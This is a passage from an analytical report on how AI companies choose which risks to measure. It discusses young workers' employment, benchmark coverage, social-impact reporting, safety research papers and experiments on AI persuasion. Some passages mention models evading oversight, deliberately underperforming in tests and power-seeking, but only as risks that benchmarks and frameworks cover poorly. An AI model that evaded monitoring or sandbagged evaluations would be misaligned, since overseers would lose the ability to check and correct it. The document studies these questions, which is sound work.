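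Franklin argues that companies cover risks when doing so serves their commercial interests and neglect those they help cause. Safer models are easier to sell, whereas limits on job loss or market power could reduce sales. He does not expect any company to write binding rules about its own market concentration. His argument explains the pattern without assuming bad faith, but it doesn't show that commercial interests caused it.

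Companies also influence the policies that they say should deal with these effects. A developer's claim to be leaving job loss to governments is much weaker if it lobbies against a tax meant to pay for it or a reporting duty meant to measure it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this influence to grow as AI companies become wealthier.

Companies' lack of authority over society-wide effects is a convincing reason for them not to promise remedies, but not a convincing reason for them not to share information. An AI company cannot retrain a country's accountants, but it can report how much accounting work its model does. Franklin suggests that regulators require reports of AI-related workforce changes above a set size, much as banks must report large exposures. Employers would have to supply some of that information, since they know which jobs they cut, but an AI company could volunteer its part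 now.

### Tracking one effect: jobs for young workers

The best-known attempt to track job loss, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), shows how much researchers can learn from good data. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect, then compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, with employment in June 2026.

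They found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left it 19% lower in the exposed jobs than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with a 15% gap a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

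Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. Using Anthropic's index, the researchers also found that young people's employment fell in jobs where people mainly use Claude to do tasks for them, but not in jobs where it mainly assists them. This supports the earlier point that a model's effect on jobs depends on how employers use it. The researchers needed usage data from an AI company to test it this way.

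The cause of the decline in junior hiring is still disputed. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains much of it, because managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners from a distance and so hire experienced people instead. Remote work and AI affect largely the same office jobs, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analysed exposure to AI and remote work separately, each predicted a junior share of new hires about five percentage points lower in high-exposure occupations than in low-exposure ones. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from chance. Firms and regions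 that had actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

Other evidence supports this. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* emphasises that the decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. It also links the two explanations, suggesting that remote work may have broken junior jobs into routine digital tasks that AI could then take over.

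Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation with Lambert and Schindler's measure. For workers aged 22 to 25, the table shows how far employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth, after different adjustments.

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
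| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Remote work explains little of the gap in these data, but education accounts for about half of it. After all three adjustments, the remaining gap could be due to chance. Education might be a separate cause, perhaps because graduates faced a weak job market for reasons unrelated to AI. Or it might be part of how AI affects jobs, since models are good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach.

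The two studies contradict each other less directly than it may seem. Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires, with data ending in 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure how many young people have jobs, with data ending in mid-2026. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out large effects of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise call their findings early indicators, not proof of cause, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), and note that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

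Their research group now updates the main results every month. A company could use such a measure in a public commitment without waiting for economists to agree on the cause. It might promise, for example, to publish detailed usage data for any occupation in which young people's employment falls 10% behind. A rule that required proof that a particular model was responsible might never take effect.

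## Do easily measured risks crowd out harder ones?

Companies pay uneven attention to AI risks, and they have better tests for some risks than for others. The tests may explain the attention. For example, companies may work on biology because they can score a model on virology questions, and ignore job loss because they have no such test for it. However, any uneven list of risks would seem to confirm this explanation. A testable version is that when someone rewards work on easily measured risks, people do less work on other risks than they would have done without the reward. Neglect alone doesn't prove this, because a company may ignore a risk for other reasons, such as cost, politics or a belief that governments should handle it.

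### Why rewarding one task can shrink another

The theory comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a worker who divides attention among several tasks for an employer who can measure only some of the results. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured results, the worker spends more time on those tasks and may spend less on the rest. One of their examples was the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers might drill pupils in basic skills and neglect curiosity or good writing, which the tests don't measure. The employer may do better to pay a fixed salary, since people will usually do some work of each kind without a bonus.

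An AI company is in a similar position to the teacher. Regulators, customers and journalists can see its models' scores on a virology test, but they can't easily see how hard it worked to find out whether a model would deceive its overseers. If the company's reputation depends on the visible scores, it has a reason to shift staff towards virology testing.

This invented example is much simpler than Holmström and Milgrom's model. A company divides 10 units of effort between an easily measured risk, which gets x units, and a harder one, which gets y, to maximize a√x + b√y. The numbers a and b are the rewards for each kind of work, and the square roots mean that each extra unit achieves less than the one before. The company does best when one more unit would add the same amount on either side, which happens when x/y = (a/b)². If a and b start out equal, doubling a therefore makes x four times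 as large as y.

| Rewards | Total effort | Easily measured risk | Harder risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Doubled for the easily measured risk | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Doubled for the easily measured risk | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Equal | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

With a budget of 10 units, doubling the reward for work on the easily measured risk cuts work on the harder risk from 5 units to 2. If the budget also grows to 25 units, the harder risk gets 5 units again, although its share has fallen from half to a fifth.

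Whether the harder risk has lost anything in that case depends on why the budget grew. If the reward itself brought in the extra 15 units, for instance because a government worried about pandemics paid for more biologists, the harder risk is no worse off than before. But if the company would have expanded to 25 units anyway, equal rewards would have given the harder risk 12.5 units, and the doubled reward left it with 7.5 fewer. A falling share of attention is consistent with either explanation. This matters for AI because total attention to safety has been growing. The number of companies with a safety framework more than doubled in 2025.

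The example also assumes that the two kinds of work compete for the same people. A virologist who writes laboratory questions can't easily switch to labour economics, so tests for biological weapons probably take few people away from the study of job loss. Competition is more likely between testing a model's hacking skills and testing whether it evades monitoring, because the same engineers could do either. Some work addresses two risks at once. A monitoring system that catches a criminal misusing a model may also catch the model acting on its own, in which case rewarding work on one risk also increases work on the other.

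### What public benchmarks test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi and colleagues (2025) took all 194,955 questions from six benchmarks that companies often cite when they release a model and compared them with the EU Code of Practice's list of 13 dangerous abilities and nine dangerous tendencies. Experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, matched the experts' labels better than two competitors did, so the researchers used it to label the whole set.

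Nearly 60% of the questions come from one benchmark, MMLU, a set of academic and professional exam questions. Prandi and colleagues therefore also averaged the results across the six benchmarks. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, 31.2% its reliability and 17.2% discriminatory bias. A question could count in more than one category. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

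The researchers then worked out which abilities and tendencies contribute to each of the Code's four systemic risks. The last column below shows how many questions dealt with the ability most central to each risk.

| Risk in the EU Code | Questions counted | As a share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
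| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN abilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight |

Only 0.3% of the questions concern manipulation directly. The figure of 88.2% for manipulation is misleading because it includes invented facts and bias as parts of manipulation, although a model that gets the date of a battle wrong is not manipulating anyone. It was also reached by adding the categories together, even though one question can belong to several.

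The smaller figures have problems too. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 fall under misalignment, and most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. More than half of the CBRN total comes from questions that the language model classed as testing a "tendency to deploy harmfully". Almost all of these are from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, so the label is hard to believe. The direct counts of 17 and 31 are probably a better guide, and they make the shortage look worse.

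Prandi and colleagues write that the dominance of a few topics "crowds out" the evaluation of other risks. A single count of questions by risk can't show this. MMLU tests knowledge, and its questions are counted under invented facts only because a wrong answer to a factual question looks like an invented fact. Writing them didn't take the place of work on a self-replication test. BBQ, one specialised benchmark, supplies 96.4% of the questions on bias, and nothing suggests that its makers would otherwise have studied hacking.

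The number of questions is also a poor measure of effort. A researcher can collect thousands of exam questions from existing sources, while an expert may need weeks to build one realistic hacking task. Irregular's 226 challenges for GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, would add only about 0.1% to a count of 194,955 questions, but they measure a model's hacking skill far better than MMLU does.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) reviewed specialised safety tests from about the same time and reached nearly the opposite ranking to the count of the six benchmarks. He described cybersecurity testing as quite mature, citing a set of tests from Meta that covers offensive hacking and phishing, among other things. Another set, from the industry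 group MLCommons, covers 12 hazards, including CBRN weapons. He found that testing for manipulation, the best-covered risk in the six-benchmark count, was still at an early stage. He also cited a survey of 144 safety datasets on subjects from toxic content to power-seeking, but warned that many are narrow and that tests written by AI models can be unreliable.

Prandi and colleagues knew they had left such tests out. They wanted to compare what the Code requires with what companies most often publish as evidence, and their selection is reasonable for that purpose. But it can't support a conclusion about how much work the whole field puts into each risk.

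Some of the gaps have also narrowed since 2025, as the tests of Astra's skills in biology and hacking show. For loss of control, OpenAI has mainly added monitoring. Monitoring may protect people better than a benchmark would, but it doesn't give outsiders a common score for comparing models.

### What companies report about social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines what developers and others publish about seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It covers 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scores each document from 0 to 3 on each subject, giving 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result, and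 3 for an evaluation with enough detail to interpret.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for evaluations by outsiders. Part of that difference comes from how the researchers chose their sample. They searched for outside evaluations of each subject, so they included an outside paper on bias because it evaluated bias. They included developers' reports because a model had been released, and scored them 0 on every subject they left out. The comparison is therefore better evidence that developers report little than that outsiders are three times as thorough.

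Of the subjects compared, sensitive content received the most consistent attention, while only 8% of developers' reports mentioned data and moderation labour. To find out why, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers. One said that people know better how to measure sensitive content, whereas the other subjects are "fairly nebulous and hard to measure". This is some of the most direct evidence that measurability affects what developers evaluate.

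Other interviewees gave different reasons. One said that companies worry about toxic output because it damages their reputation, while bias and unequal performance harm it less. Another said that evaluations often happen only when they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A third thought that developers had stopped reporting environmental costs because the subject had become sensitive and they didn't want to look bad.

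The environmental figures fit that last explanation well. The four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 out of 3 on environmental costs, but the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Different developers released models in those two quarters, which may account for some of the fall, but Reuel and colleagues also found less reporting over time when they compared releases from the same developer. A developer that once published an estimate of a model's energy use could presumably produce another, although outsiders face obstacles because some computing providers won't disclose where their data centres are.

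Bias may be a similar case. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its earlier language models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. One interviewee at a commercial developer said that, given the political climate, bias was something "we downplay". But the general trend is noisier than for the environment, because the average score for bias rose again in the last quarter of the study.

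These findings support a weaker claim than crowding out. Some developers do less on subjects they find hard to measure, but they also drop subjects they have already measured. The study doesn't show whether the people who once calculated carbon emissions moved to testing for hate speech, left the company or carried on without publishing their results.

### What researchers work on

Research papers are a closer measure of effort, since each takes months to write. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large companies and six American universities. With help from a language model, they classified 1,178 as work on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with high-risk uses and harms after release, such as medicine,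 finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

Only 4% of all the companies' papers on generative AI, not just those on safety, dealt with any of these subjects. That was 67 of 1,527 papers, after the researchers divided credit among co-authors. Six corporate papers were about behavioural problems such as flattery or persuasion, and none of the six examined addiction or users' relationships with chatbots.

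Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harms. The university results weaken the commercial part of that explanation, because university researchers don't sell chatbots, yet only 6% of their papers covered the same subjects. These researchers may have lacked access to companies' data on how people use the products, and Strauss and colleagues consider that lack of access a serious problem in itself. If so, missing data is as much a cause as a preference for easier risks.

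Their method may also miss relevant papers. The search terms for behavioural problems included "persuasion", "addictive" and "sycophancy" but not "manipulation" or "emotional reliance". A company that publishes few papers may still do a lot of research. The researchers found that publications fell between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind, which was reportedly keeping more of its research private for competitive reasons.

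An older study allows a better test of whether measurability determines what safety researchers work on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, placing each in the single category that fit it best.

| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to train models on human feedback | 31 | 39% |
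| Interpretability: translating a model's internal workings into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The remaining eight papers covered honesty, designs meant to be safe from the start, the removal of dangerous knowledge, and small demonstrations of misaligned behaviour.

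Researchers do not seem to have chosen the most measurable subjects. Tests for dangerous abilities produce clear scores, but fewer than one paper in eight was about them. Interpretability was the second most common subject, even though it is hard to know whether a description of a model's internal workings is correct. The three companies had published no papers on controlling misaligned models, although a developer can test such controls directly.

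Delaney and colleagues explain some of the pattern differently, by how much each subject would improve a company's reputation, help it meet regulations or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot answer questions more helpfully, so companies would pay for it even if they cared little about safety. The study is now dated and doesn't count unpublished work. The last row of the table shows that OpenAI later expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in, so an incident seems to have influenced the company more than any new way of measuring the risk.

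### Benchmarks and frameworks favour different risks

Public benchmarks and company frameworks focus on different dangers, which suggests that a general pull towards measurable risks does not shape the whole field. The six benchmarks in Prandi and colleagues' study mostly test for invented facts, unreliable answers and bias, which the twelve company frameworks barely touch on. The frameworks concentrate on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and about half the frameworks also name automated AI research. The benchmarks contain only 48 direct questions on biological weapons and cyberattacks combined, and none on automated AI research.

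This contrast rules out the simplest version of the claim, that the risks easiest to score get the most attention everywhere. Benchmark writers and framework writers want different things. A benchmark is most useful to researchers if it is public, cheap to run and applicable to every model. A company writing a framework is looking for catastrophic risks, and it may keep its tests private because a good set of questions about pathogens would help an attacker.

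Measurability could still affect which risks each group chooses. A benchmark writer may choose bias over self-replication because bias can be tested with multiple-choice questions, and a company may choose hacking over manipulation because a break-in either works or fails. But measurability would then be leading the two groups to different risks, and work on one group's risks wouldn't obviously reduce work on the other's.

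### Is persuasion hard to measure?

Persuasion is a good test of whether the risks companies leave out are the unmeasurable ones, because OpenAI stopped tracking it in 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that have since measured it, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the main experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a neutral, non-political chat. The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The debaters, for example, chose the proposals, got about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of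 up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved so little that it could have been chance. When the researchers then slowed the AI to human speed and limited its replies to about 51 words, instead of nearly 300, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the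 Children.

Persuasion in conversation can therefore be measured fairly precisely. The AI's lead over uncoached elite debaters is plausibly between 3.1 and 6.1 points, a much narrower range than the laboratory trial of novices described earlier left for help with biology. A company could set a threshold for persuasion in these terms, such as a model that beats expert persuaders by five points. The tie at human speed also suggests testing a safeguard that limits how much a model can write when someone uses it to argue about politics.

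Measuring a conversation differs from measuring an influence campaign. These participants had agreed to a long exchange, gave their opinions immediately afterwards, and received no opposing messages at the same time. Voters may scroll past a chatbot's post without reading it. But companies accept a similar gap between test and harm in biology, where they use a model's answers to written questions as a proxy for what a terrorist could do in a laboratory.

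The experiments came out 14 months after OpenAI's April 2025 decision on persuasion, so they can't show what the company could have measured at the time. Still, OpenAI's stated objection was about severity, so difficulty of measurement is a poor explanation for the decision.

### Comparing measurability with coverage

The table below compares some of the risks discussed so far by how easy they are to measure and how many of the twelve frameworks name them.

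| | Named in about half the frameworks or more | Named in few or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to measure** | Skill at cyberattacks; knowledge useful for biological weapons | Persuasion in conversation; employment of young workers in exposed jobs; energy used to train a model |
| **Harder to measure** | Automated AI research | Concentration of power; damage to shared information; deliberate underperformance in tests |

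Measurability alone does not decide coverage, since several risks fall outside the top left and bottom right. Persuasion and employment are measurable but mostly left out, and many companies list automated AI research although it is hard to measure.

Some of these placements are debatable. One could call automated research measurable because a company can time its own projects, though faster research could also come from more staff or computing power. Biological weapons could move down a row if one counts real help in a laboratory instead of answers to questions, and measurability would then explain even less of the pattern.

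Employment is the most debatable case. Researchers can track young workers' jobs through payroll records, but no test before a model's release can show whom employers will hire. One could therefore narrow the claim to say that companies favour risks they can test in advance. This version explains how companies treat hacking, biological knowledge and job loss better than the original does. Persuasion remains an exception, since a company could test for it before a release with an experiment like Hackenburg and colleagues'.

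The table covers too few risks to show how much measurability contributes to a company's decisions, only that something else must contribute too. Severity and speed are the obvious candidates, because hacking, biological weapons and runaway AI research could all lead to a sudden disaster.

*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains how a company's definition of a disaster can determine which risks it measures before anyone designs a test. The paper treats a safety framework as what social scientists call a measurement model, a method of estimating something that nobody can observe directly. A court, for example, can't observe how likely a defendant is to reoffend, so it might estimate this from criminal history and drug use. A company likewise estimates the risk of catastrophe from an AI model's test results, and if it defines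 catastrophe poorly, the estimate will be poor too.

Kasirzadeh's argument is about the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, which defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without the model. Kasirzadeh points out that this definition misses two kinds of harm. Several models might together cause harm that none could cause alone, as when a criminal combines answers from two systems that each passed its tests, or when many systems automate work across the economy. A model might also contribute indirectly, for instance by spreading misinformation that gradually destroys trust in elections. A company could measure both kinds of harm perfectly and still leave them out, because neither would be a catastrophe caused directly by one model.

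Anthropic has since replaced that policy. OpenAI's newer governance framework covers a broader range of causes but is still limited to single incidents, which leaves out harm that accumulates. Kasirzadeh suggests adding separate frameworks for collective and indirect harms, perhaps using simulations of how models interact, but admits that such simulations might not predict the real world well. If the available tools for these harms are weak, a company that adopted the broader definition would still face the measurement problem.

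Kasirzadeh describes exclusion, not crowding out. If a company defines the risks in its framework in a way that excludes job loss, its testing for biological weapons hasn't taken resources from work on job loss, and hiring fewer testers would not add job loss to the framework.

### What data would show crowding out

The evidence shows that some risks get more attention than others, although which ones differs by source. Whether a risk can be measured sometimes affects how much attention it gets. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is measurable, and some developers told Reuel and colleagues that they neglect subjects they can't easily measure. But none of the studies shows that the favoured risks took people, money or computing time from the others. Each counted questions, reports or papers, and none recorded what the same staff would otherwise have done.

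A company could supply the missing data by publishing each quarter how many staff hours and how much computing power it devotes to each risk. These figures would reveal little that could help an attacker. They would be most informative when the rewards change. For example, OpenAI's records from around April 2025, when it dropped persuasion, would show whether the people who had tested for it moved to biology and cybersecurity, and whether the total resources for all risks grew or stayed the same.

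The EU Code offers another way to test for crowding out, because it gives signatories a strong reason to work on its four listed risks. Suppose companies cut the hours they spent on bias by 10% in the year after signing, while similar companies that had not signed increased theirs by 5%. The 15-percentage-point difference would be reasonable evidence of crowding out, provided the two groups had followed similar trends before. If hours on bias rose equally in both groups, the Code would have added work on its four risks without taking any from bias.

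A company could also take a precaution based on Holmström and Milgrom's theory without waiting for the results. They argued that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that a bonus for the first kind can't draw effort from the second. A company could give a separate team a fixed budget for risks such as deception by models or dependence on chatbots, and judge the team on the quality of its investigations instead of on test scores. If the company also published that team's budget each year, outsiders could see whether it shrank when a new rule or a competitor's release made another risk more urgent.
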